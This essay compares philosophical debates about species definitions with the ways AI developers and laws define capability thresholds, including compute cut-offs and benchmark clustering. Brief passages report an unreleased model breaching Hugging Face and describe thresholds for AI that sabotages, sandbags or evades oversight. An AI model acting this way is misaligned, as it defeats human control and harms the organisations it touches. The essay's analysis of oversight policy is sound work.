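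De Queiroz explains why such conflicts are common. When one population splits into two, the halves may come to look different, occupy different niches and lose the ability to interbreed, but these changes happen at different times and in no fixed order. Biologists agree that there is one species before the first change and two after the last, but in the grey zone between, their count depends on which definition they use.

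### Kitcher, Dupré and Ereshefsky

Monists think one definition of "species" is correct, even if no one has found it yet, while pluralists think several are equally correct. The three best-known pluralists say this is because evolution has divided organisms in several ways, and that better knowledge would not reduce these to one.

Philip Kitcher bases his species pluralism on two kinds of explanation in biology. A biologist can explain a panda's thumb by the genes and development that produce it in each animal, or by the natural selection that favoured thumbs in the panda's ancestors. Kitcher thinks the first kind of explanation requires species defined by structural similarities, and the second requires species defined as lineages of ancestors and descendants. Elliott Sober replied in *Sets, species, and evolution* (1984) that an active research programme depends on the lineage definition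 but not on the structural one. Biologists also group organisms by structure, for example as males or females, but they don't call those groups species.

Dupré allows many more classifications. He holds that organisms have many real similarities and differences, and that our purposes determine which ones we should classify by. Foresters often care more about the geographic races of a tree than about its species, because trees of the same species can need different conditions. In his earlier work, Dupré even accepted species defined by properties that matter to cooks. Critics find this too generous. Cooks' interests may have no more bearing on the meaning of "species" in biology than the everyday sense of "work" has on its meaning in physics. In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), named after Dupré's position, Robert Wilson argues that an integrative conception of species is a real alternative to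 this pluralism.

Marc Ereshefsky accepts only lineages as species, but holds that interbreeding, common descent and ecological selection divide the tree of life into different types of lineage. He thinks particular species, such as *Homo sapiens*, are real, but doubts that they all belong to a real category, "species", because he finds no feature that all species share and that genera and other larger groups lack. He would replace the word "species" with "biospecies", "phylospecies" and "ecospecies".

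Brigandt (2002), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, accepts species pluralism but would keep the word "species". On his account, the rival definitions arose because people noticed that organisms fall into recognisable groups and looked for the causes. Such a general concept becomes useless if it no longer supports generalisations across a field and its replacements deal with unrelated questions. Brigandt thinks "species" has not reached that point, because interbreeding, descent and selection overlap and reinforce one another.

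Pluralism alone does not show that any of the groups are real. Stanford (1995), in *For Pluralism and Against Realism About Species*, accepts several definitions but holds that each divides organisms according to what biologists want to explain at the time.

### The fear of Babel

Ghiselin and other monists fear that pluralism will lead biologists to use the same word for different things and misunderstand one another. Dupré replies that this depends on what the pluralist proposes. If bacteriologists and ornithologists define species differently, there is little risk of confusion, because bacteria and birds are easy to tell apart. Confusion is more likely when people classify the same organisms in several ways.

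Dupré defends a minimal monism for that case. He argues that biologists, gardeners and foresters should share one general reference system, and that "species" should mean its basic unit. The system can draw on ancestry, shape and ecology in different proportions for different organisms. Specialists who need other groupings may use them, but under other names. An ecologist may find it useful to treat scavenging rats as a basic kind, but that does not make them a species. Dupré acknowledges that this is a retreat from the stronger pluralism he defended in 1993.

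Dupré also wants names to keep applying to the same organisms, even when a different classification would follow ancestry more closely. Some biologists want to count birds as reptiles because birds descend from reptiles. He sees no case for this, since specialists already know the ancestry and everyone else would have to relearn a familiar word.

A related objection is that pluralists must accept every proposed definition of species. Pluralists answer that a definition still has to meet ordinary scientific standards, such as consistency and testable assumptions. For instance, the interbreeding definition assumes that interbreeding keeps lineages stable, which biologists can check.

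### Four definitions of one danger

Pluralists about species argue that no single definition of a species will serve every enquiry, because organisms are related in several real ways, these relations don't always group them the same way, and different enquiries depend on different relations. One can try the same argument on a threshold for "dangerous biological capability".

Assessors could define this danger by the tasks a model completes without human help, such as planning an experiment. They could define it by the uplift that the model gives novices. They could also ask whether the model replaces human expertise, so that a novice with the model does as well as a novice with a specialist on call. Or they could estimate the change in expected harm:

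$$\Delta H = n\,(p_m - p_0)\,h$$

Here $n$ is the expected number of attempts per year by people with access to the model, $p_m$ is their chance of success with it, $p_0$ is their chance without it, and $h$ is the average harm from a success, given everyone's defences. The formula leaves out people whom the model encourages to try.

In a hypothetical harmless practice project, 10 per cent of novices succeed with existing tools and 40 per cent succeed with a specialist on call. If we assume, generously, that these rates carry over to a real weapon and that every success does the same harm, we can measure expected harm in extra successes per year.

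Model A gives correct but terse answers that only trained biologists can follow. It is widely used, and its users make one attempt a year. Model B is a patient tutor with patchy knowledge, and it is so expensive to run that its users make only 0.02 attempts a year. Model C studies photographs of a novice's work and corrects mistakes, a skill that the task test doesn't cover, and its users make 0.2 attempts a year. Twelve per cent of novices succeed with Model A, 30 per cent with Model B and 45 per cent with Model C, which gives the following results.

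| Definition | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 80% of tasks | 90%, above | 60%, below | 70%, below |
| Measured uplift | 15 percentage points | 2 points, below | 20 points, above | 35 points, above |
| Expertise replaced | 40% of novices succeed | 12%, below | 30%, below | 45%, above |
| Change in expected harm | 0.01 extra successes a year | 0.02, above | 0.004, below | 0.07, above |

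Any two of these definitions classify at least one model differently. Four assessors, each using a different definition, could therefore accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which models are dangerous.

Invented figures show only that such conflicts are possible. The philosopher Michael Ruse once argued that the different ways of grouping organisms coincide. More recently, Matthew Barker has argued that many interbreeding species and ecological species don't differ in ways that matter to explanation or prediction. If the same were true of real AI models, so that those with high task scores also gave the most uplift, the choice of definition would seldom matter.

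Where the choice of definition does matter, each one suits a different decision. A developer can easily repeat a task test on many versions of a model during training, so the test is useful as an early warning. A threshold of 80 per cent is too high for that purpose, since models B and C fall below it and still help novices. With a threshold of 50 per cent, all three models would go on to closer testing.

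Uplift suits a decision about release because it measures what the new model would add to what people already have, but it depends on the baseline. If other tools improved until 35 per cent of novices could finish the project without Model C, and 45 per cent still finished with it, the model's uplift would fall from 35 points to 10. If a developer instead compared each new model with the last one, five models that each added 10 points would raise the success rate from 10 to 60 per cent without any of them reaching the 15-point threshold.

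The comparison with a specialist is better for following models over several years, as long as assessors keep the 40 per cent benchmark fixed. It also fits the worry that a shortage of expert help is what now holds amateurs back. Expected harm suits a government that has to divide money between AI safeguards, vaccines and disease surveillance, because it lets the government compare all three in the same terms. But the estimate depends on the number of attempts, which nobody can measure well. If people with access to Model A made 0.4 attempts a year instead of one, its expected harm would fall to 0.008, below the threshold.

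A monist could reply that expected harm is the real definition and the other three are evidence for it. De Queiroz similarly argues that modern definitions of species all treat them as parts of separately evolving lineages, and that separate niches or barriers to breeding are only evidence that lineages have separated. For example, the ecological definition in *Species Concepts in Modern Literature*, a list from the American science-education organisation NCSE, begins with "a lineage". Critics answer that people who deny that asexual organisms form species disagree about what a species is, not about evidence. They add that biologists need the supposedly secondary properties to tell when one lineage has become two.

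The monist reply works better for thresholds than for species, because safety policies share the aim of preventing harm, while biologists have no comparable single aim. But a developer that defined danger as expected harm would still have to estimate it from task scores and trials, and decide how much weight to give each when they conflicted.

Rival definitions create a real risk of confusion because they apply to the same models. If two developers both announced that their models were below the biological threshold, one might mean that its model gave novices little help and the other that its model passed fewer than 80 per cent of a set of tasks. To avoid this, companies could follow Dupré's minimal monism by reserving the threshold's public name for one agreed definition and reporting other results under separate names, such as "task score".

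### One threshold and the category of thresholds

Ereshefsky's distinction between a species and the category "species" also applies to capability thresholds. A particular threshold could track something real even if capability thresholds in general have nothing important in common. The automated research threshold might correspond to the point at which AI progress begins to speed itself up. The biological threshold concerns what beginners can do with help, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same causes.

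A policy or law attaches stronger safeguards to every capability threshold, and other levels of ability lack this feature. But the feature comes from people, not from the AI systems. Evidence that the threshold for automated research marks a sharp boundary would therefore not show that the biological threshold is any less conventional, and the same holds in reverse.

The point also applies to the four definitions of biological danger. Models that can replace a specialist might form a cluster of similar systems, but models that raise expected harm include both A and C, which have little else in common. A raises expected harm by reaching many people, and C does so by teaching people well.

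The general idea of a capability threshold could still be useful under Brigandt's conditions, because it leads researchers to look for the level of ability at which each kind of serious harm becomes much easier. Some lessons also carry over from one danger to another. For example, weak elicitation can hide a model's skill at AI research as easily as its skill at biology. But these lessons are mostly about testing and would hold even if the abilities were unrelated.

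### Where the analogy is weakest

Members of a species are alike largely because they share ancestors, but developers design AI models, and models past the same threshold may come from unrelated projects. Being artificial does not in itself stop them from forming a natural kind, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that synthetic elements are still candidates for natural kinds. But models past a threshold are grouped more like predators than like a species. Jaguars, rattlesnakes and storks are all predators because of what they do, and philosophers disagree about whether groups of this sort are natural kinds.

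Pluralism can accommodate this difference, because it requires only that several properties matter and that they don't always occur together. Monists are in a weaker position, since they can no longer appeal to lineages as what all the definitions have in common. We also lose a reason to expect models on the same side of a threshold to be alike in untested ways. Because models are designed, developers can also train them towards or away from a particular test. A developer could weaken Model A on exactly the topics in the task test, which would lower its score but might leave much of the danger in place.

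Most species also change slowly. Dupré's case for stable names assumes that organisms stay much the same while biologists learn more about them, whereas a model can gain new tools within weeks. Bacteria are a closer comparison to AI models because they pick up genes from their neighbours as well as inheriting them. Different parts of one bacterium's genome therefore have different histories, and microbiologists get different species depending on which genes they compare. One of their definitions is meant to provide a stable classification for medicine and research. Stable definitions are at least as useful for AI, because without them nobody could compare this year's results with last year's. The verdict on a particular model can go out of date sooner, so it should include a date.

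Darwin thought that the gaps between species arise partly because intermediate forms die out. Nothing closely similar happens to AI models. When developers release a model's weights for download, people can keep using it after better ones appear, so intermediate models survive. The analogy between thresholds and species therefore holds better for de Queiroz's grey zone than for the gaps that normally make species easy to recognise.

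The most important difference is that capability thresholds exist to trigger duties. Conservation laws attach duties to some species, but a biologist can usually define species one way in one paper and another way in the next. A developer about to release Model A has to decide whether to add safeguards, so the policy needs either a single definition or a rule for combining several, even if researchers go on using all four. A policy that required safeguards for any model meeting at least one definition would cover all three models in the table, while one that required them only for models meeting all four would cover none.

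The objection that pluralists must accept any definition is also harder to answer for capability thresholds than for species. Testability and consistency may be enough to exclude bad definitions of species, because biologists usually have little to gain from where the line falls. A developer, however, can save a lot of money if its model falls below a threshold. All four definitions of biological danger could meet these standards, and each developer in the example could still choose one that put its own model below the threshold. Model A's developer could choose uplift, and the developers of B and C could choose tasks passed. Developers therefore need to commit to a definition before they see the results.

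## What the policies and laws say their thresholds pick out

Developers define capability thresholds in their published policies, and the wording shows what they take a threshold to be. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 contains four capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google was still assessing models against both kinds of level in October 2026, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

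The table sorts these thresholds by what they refer to. A threshold with two alternative conditions can appear twice. None of the thresholds refers to a feature inside a model, such as its size or structure.

| The line refers to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human skill level | Helping people with basic technical training make known weapons; standing in for rare specialists in making new ones; replacing all research staff | Helping novices make known weapons (High) or experts make new ones (Critical); matching a mid-career research engineer (High) or surpassing research scientists (Critical) | Replacing any team of AI researchers at Google |
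| An outcome | None | Automating attacks on well-defended targets (High); breaking into many critical systems unaided (Critical); producing a biological threat unaided (Critical) | Extra expected harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; undermining human control |
| A rate of progress | AI progress at twice its earlier pace | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (Critical) | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
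| A position of trust | AI systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets | None | None |

### What the lines refer to

Anthropic's first threshold starts from a science undergraduate, while its second covers AI that could stand in for the few specialists, perhaps hundreds, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains that with such a model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists.

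A comparison with people also needs a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, and Google suggests one without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed, but a model can then be past the threshold even if a free competing model already gives novices the same help.

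It is less clear how many people the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold in biology could refer to enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. The commentary also objects that the High threshold in cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks, even though AI might make human attackers far more dangerous before it can replace them.

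Google's method sounds most like a search for natural boundaries. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need. An essentialist would welcome such a set, because every model able to cause the harm would have to have it. But Google's published levels don't list these sets. The one for biological and similar weapons covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add "expected harm at severe scale". This specifies a result but not the abilities that produce it. Two models could reach the level through different abilities, and the same model could fall below it if governments improved their defences.

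In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI claims a difference in kind between its two levels. High capabilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical ones could open pathways without precedent. This distinction sorts threats rather than models, and a small improvement in a model might be enough to open a new pathway. The detailed wording also includes matters of degree. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model that can do this in thirty such systems doesn't obviously differ in kind from one that can do it in three.

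OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it meets five criteria: the harm has a plausible causal path, it is severe, existing tools can't produce it, it is immediate or impossible to remedy, and evaluators can measure capabilities that closely track the danger. OpenAI lists five other areas, including autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), that don't yet meet these criteria, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously. A danger can be real before anyone can measure it, so the list of tracked categories partly reflects what evaluators can currently test.

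All three companies have a threshold for the pace of AI research, but they define it differently. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace. OpenAI's is progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, so that a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. Google gives no number. If Anthropic and OpenAI measured from the same baseline, AI progress at three times that pace would meet Anthropic's number but not OpenAI's.

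The companies also differ in how they would respond once the threshold is crossed. OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and an outside review of its risk report. A company can reasonably set a higher threshold if its response is more burdensome, but the threshold then depends on a judgement about that burden as well as an estimate of when research becomes dangerous.

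Google's version covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so whether a model meets it depends partly on its history. If one copy had sped up a laboratory's research and an identical copy had never run, only the first would literally fit. Google also expects acceleration to come from models combined with workflows "rather than the model alone". This supports the idea that the natural unit for this threshold, if it has one, is a research operation.

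Anthropic's and Google's thresholds for replacing researchers also depend on cost. Anthropic's condition is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and Google's is that its models could replace any team working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. A fall in chip prices could therefore move a model past either threshold without making it more capable.

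Anthropic's remaining threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It covers systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, such that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends mostly on how a model is used. A model that helps train its successor at a large AI company could be past the threshold, while the same weights on a student's laptop would not be.

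Google defines its threshold for the same danger by what a model can do. A model reaches the tracked level when it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model meets this threshold depends on the evidence as well as on the model, because a better test could show that the model was harmless and put it back below the threshold.

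### Anthropic's revisions

In all twelve policies that METR surveyed, the company explains how it will update the policy, and in eight it describes conditions for halting development plans. Anthropic publishes reasons for its changes, so readers can ask whether each change corrected a factual error or altered a choice.

Anthropic turned its autonomous replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024 because it no longer thought the abilities were dangerous enough. The original had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company learned more about the threats. Anthropic revised its belief about the link between an ability and a danger, rather than discovering where autonomous replication begins, and evidence could still show the new belief to be wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI also stopped treating autonomous replication as a tracked category, but it did so because its account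 of the threat wasn't mature enough.

In the same revision, Anthropic gave up a fixed safety buffer. Its first policy had called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) away from the threshold. Anthropic decided that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) says it saw little risk in this change for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale". The remark concerns the models of 2024, but it suggests that the company that drew the thresholds did not expect a jump at any of them.

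The March 2025 revision, in which Anthropic denied that thresholds come in natural levels, comes closest to correcting a factual belief. Anthropic had promised to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, which makes most sense if dangerous abilities emerge in groups. In the revision, it dropped that promise and split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Whether abilities emerge together is a question of fact, and Anthropic changed its answer. It also had a practical reason, saying that keeping the promise would add needless complexity.

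Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, changed what a threshold does. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic could deploy a model far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment showed that no others were needed. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid". Under the new version, a developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low.

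This choice rested on a prediction about other companies, not on any finding about where dangerous abilities begin. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

One can read the change as a weakening. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, says that one goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that had declared a certain capability unsafe without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them quickly. That reason is weaker if the company may go ahead without them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments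 that a company won't keep. But it raises the concern that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still depend largely on self-reporting.

The critics' concern would stand even if Anthropic had not reworded any threshold, because a company can reduce the duties that a threshold triggers without changing the threshold itself. Google, for instance, may consider that rivals have released similarly capable models with few protections when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it does, its model needs less protection despite having crossed the same threshold.

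Anthropic has since reworded its automated research threshold twice. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which Anthropic found could be read as doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 it said it meant the pace. The difference between the two readings is large. In the company's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined improvement. Two such years in one would bring an improvement of $9 \times 9 = 81$ times. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms but didn't change the supply of computing power, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year, and the combined improvement would be $3 \times 9 = 27$ times. Since $27 = 9^{1.5}$, that is only one and a half times the normal pace.

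The July 2026 revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI systems that do research, but their help keeps it steady. These systems have doubled the pace from what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend may continue instead of accelerating. In the growth model described earlier, this case corresponds to the balance point where $a$ equals $b$.

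The current wording also reduces the false alarms that a doubling test can cause, by requiring that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that continuing the trend would probably bring still more acceleration. It reduces delays by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has been hard to turn into something measurable. Anthropic therefore treats the wording as an attempt to describe something that exists independently of the policy. In that respect the revision corrected the earlier description, although the factor of two is still Anthropic's choice.

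In May 2026 Anthropic also redrew its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The original test, added in March 2025, was whether a model could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. The test is now whether the model can replace rare specialists. Among the four definitions of biological danger, this is a move from measured uplift to expertise replaced. Anthropic's wording now includes the factual claim that scarce expertise is the main barrier to such weapons. If studies found that teams with the right specialists usually fail for other reasons, the threshold would be in the wrong place. The earlier threshold was not open to this objection because it mentioned only substantial uplift.

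OpenAI is also rewriting its policy. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says the company needs an approach that goes beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the decision to two events: an unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI company Hugging Face, and another model, Astra, showed signs that it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the existing levels in September, when its *Path to Astra* placed Astra at Critical.

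Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Such a rule would apply below the High level as well as above it, so the capability threshold would no longer determine whether a developer has to make a safety argument, though it could still affect how strong the argument must be.

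### Who sets the line in law

Legislators have mostly defined which developers and harms the law covers, and have left developers to define the capability levels.

| Law | Training compute that brings a model under the law | What the law defines | Who sets the capability levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Catastrophic risk | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Catastrophic risk, in similar terms | The developer |
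| EU AI Act and its code of practice | More than $10^{25}$ operations, as a presumption | Systemic risk and "high-impact capabilities" | The developer, if it signs the code |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. One of these duties is to describe thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but a developer could meet this duty even if the threshold it published was poorly chosen.

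OpenAI carried its own thresholds over into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework divides biological capability into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical levels of OpenAI's voluntary policy almost word for word. OpenAI (2026) says the voluntary policy "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The two documents define harm very differently, however. In its voluntary policy, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the legal document, it includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legal document's financial bar is at least a hundred times lower, yet the capability levels in biology are practically the same. The same levels could be right for both purposes if the same abilities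 bring small and large attacks within reach, but in that case the amount of harm doesn't determine where the threshold is set.

New York came closer to setting its own standard. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have found that a model created such a risk even if it was below all of its developer's thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

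The EU AI Act sets a relative capability threshold. Under the act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore leave the category without changing, because its rivals improved. A category defined relative to rivals could still be a natural kind, but this definition gives no reason to expect the leading models of 2026 and those of 2030 to pose similar dangers.

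The code of practice adds absolute levels. Companies that sign it define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities for cyber offence, loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and, where suitable, harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, but each company still decides where its tiers begin. Signing is voluntary, although a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its duties under the act.

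OpenAI has not defined tiers for harmful manipulation and believes monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than tests before release. Google has a critical level for manipulation, which it describes as exploratory. This level covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two developers can therefore face the same legal category of risk even though only one has a capability threshold for it.

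### Compute cut-offs

The cut-offs of $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ in these laws count the arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of adjustable weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, slightly less than the European cut-off. With 17 trillion tokens it takes $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, slightly more. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, and a developer can work it out before training starts. No capability threshold in the companies' policies is as determinate as that.

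But nothing special happens to a model at 16.7 trillion tokens, where the example crosses the cut-off. The cut-offs also differ between laws, so a model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train is above the European one and below the American ones.

Compute is also a crude guide to danger, and a fixed cut-off gets cruder as training methods improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{25}$ in about 2.1 years, since $3^{2.1}$ is roughly 10. The cut-off would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. Better tools and harnesses can also raise a model's performance with no further training.

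These weaknesses matter less if the cut-off only decides which developers must test their models and publish their plans. Testing a large but harmless model wastes some money, but a cut-off that directly triggered costly safeguards would impose them on harmless models and exempt small dangerous ones. Under the EU's rules, a developer above the cut-off can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the cut-off as posing such a risk. These exceptions match the rules more closely to the danger, but they require the kind of judgement that an exact number avoids. OpenAI notes that its voluntary policy, unlike its legal one, doesn't depend on compute thresholds.

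Another exact measure is now under discussion. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki argues that much of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore track how well their models do this. To encourage such tracking, OpenAI released some of its own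 measurements, even though they help competitors judge its progress.

Perplexity would reflect some improvements that a count of operations misses, because a more efficient training method produces a better predictor from the same amount of compute. Comparing models would require a common test text and an adjustment for differences in how they divide text into tokens. Perplexity is also an average over the whole text, so a model with extra training on laboratory protocols could become much better at helping a novice while its perplexity on general text hardly changed.

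## Whether test scores show clusters, levels or a continuum

Perplexity would put every AI model on one scale, whereas benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, use separate scales for subjects such as coding and graduate-level science. If capability thresholds mark divisions among the models themselves, the scores should show some sign of those divisions.

If abilities cluster, models that do well on one benchmark will tend to do well on others, and a few underlying quantities will account for most of the differences between models. If there are real levels, models will fall into groups with few in between, or their behaviour will change abruptly as they improve. Scores could also rise together without any gap or jump, in which case a threshold would mark a point on a continuum.

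### Traits and classes

A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that varies by degree, such as skill at arithmetic. A latent class is an unobserved group that something either belongs to or doesn't, such as the carriers of a virus. If a capability is a latent trait, policy writers have to choose a point along it for the threshold, but if models fall into latent classes, they could set the threshold at the boundary between classes.

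Factor analysis is the usual method for finding latent traits in test scores. Its simplest version assumes that each score depends on one trait plus error:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, and $\theta_i$ is how much of the trait the model has. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly scores on the test depend on the trait. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this test requires. Analysts see only the scores and estimate the loadings and trait levels that fit them best.

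The table gives invented scores for eight models whose ability rises in equal steps. The troubleshooting test has a loading of 10 and the planning test a loading of 8.

| Ability | Troubleshooting score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| 2 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 16 + 9 = 25 |
| 3 | 30 + 6 = 36 | 24 − 9 = 15 |
| 4 | 40 − 6 = 34 | 32 − 9 = 23 |
| 5 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 40 − 9 = 31 |
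| 6 | 60 + 6 = 66 | 48 − 9 = 39 |
| 7 | 70 − 12 = 58 | 56 + 9 = 65 |
| 8 | 80 + 12 = 92 | 64 + 9 = 73 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.83, where 1 would be perfect, but the abilities have no natural cut-off. No model scores between 39 and 65 on the planning test, but the errors produced this gap by chance. On the troubleshooting test, the model just above the gap scores lower than the model just below it. A developer who saw only the planning scores might set a threshold at 50 and think it followed a real division.

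Latent classes can produce the same correlation. Suppose half the models belong to a class that averages 30 points on both tests and half to a class that averages 70. Within each class, scores on the two tests vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation across all models is then 0.8, because the difference between the classes accounts for 400 of the 500 units of variance in each test.

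We can distinguish these cases by the correlation within each part of the range. If there are two classes, the correlation falls to zero within each class. If ability is evenly spread and the overall correlation is the same 0.8, splitting the models at the middle of the range lowers the correlation within each half only to 0.5, because each half has a quarter of the original variance in ability while the errors are as large as before.

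### One capability or many

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, looked for this kind of structure in a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests all models with the same harness. The July 2026 data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings. Four benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid or practical work such as handling banking requests. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, so the main analysis uses those.

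Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, and a single component accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units, or 79 per cent. The next component accounted for 0.91. In random data of the same size, the second component could account for up to about 1.57 by chance. Zhu had decided beforehand to count only factors that exceeded this chance level, so the structural test yielded one factor and no separate economic ability.

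Although the structural test supported only one factor, Zhu also extracted three, and these predicted benchmark scores slightly better than an average did. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, for models not used to fit the prediction. The average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the differences between models, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, because its 95 per cent interval ran from about 2 to 5.5 percentage points.

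The two tests disagree because the structural test counts a second factor only if it accounts for a lot of shared variance, while a much smaller factor can still improve a prediction. Having only 96 configurations makes the structural test stricter. The extra factors show that one number leaves out some of what the whole set of benchmarks measures. They don't show that economic ability is distinct, because they also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks. The improvement also depends on the prediction method. Zhu got it with linear methods, which fitted best, but two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average.

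For a capability threshold, the 77 per cent is probably the more important figure, because it means we can learn a good deal about how a model will do on one benchmark from how it does on others, which is what projectibility requires. But even the better predictions were typically off by about 0.43 standard deviations, which could easily put a borderline model on the wrong side of a threshold. None of the twelve benchmarks measures how much a model helps novices with weapons, so extending the result to that ability requires a further inference.

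Zhu also looked for groups of models, using 409 configurations and the nine benchmarks with the best coverage. Two groups fit best under all three clustering methods. One had 302 mostly older models, averaging 13.7 on the leaderboard's overall index, and the other had 107 mostly newer ones, averaging 37.1.

This result does not show that the models fall into two latent classes. Zhu chose the number of groups with a measure that compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, which can't be calculated for a single group. A second measure, which can compare two groups with one, kept rising as Zhu added groups, so it gave no best number. Zhu describes the groups as tiers along a single axis of overall strength, and cutting a continuum in two would produce tiers like these.

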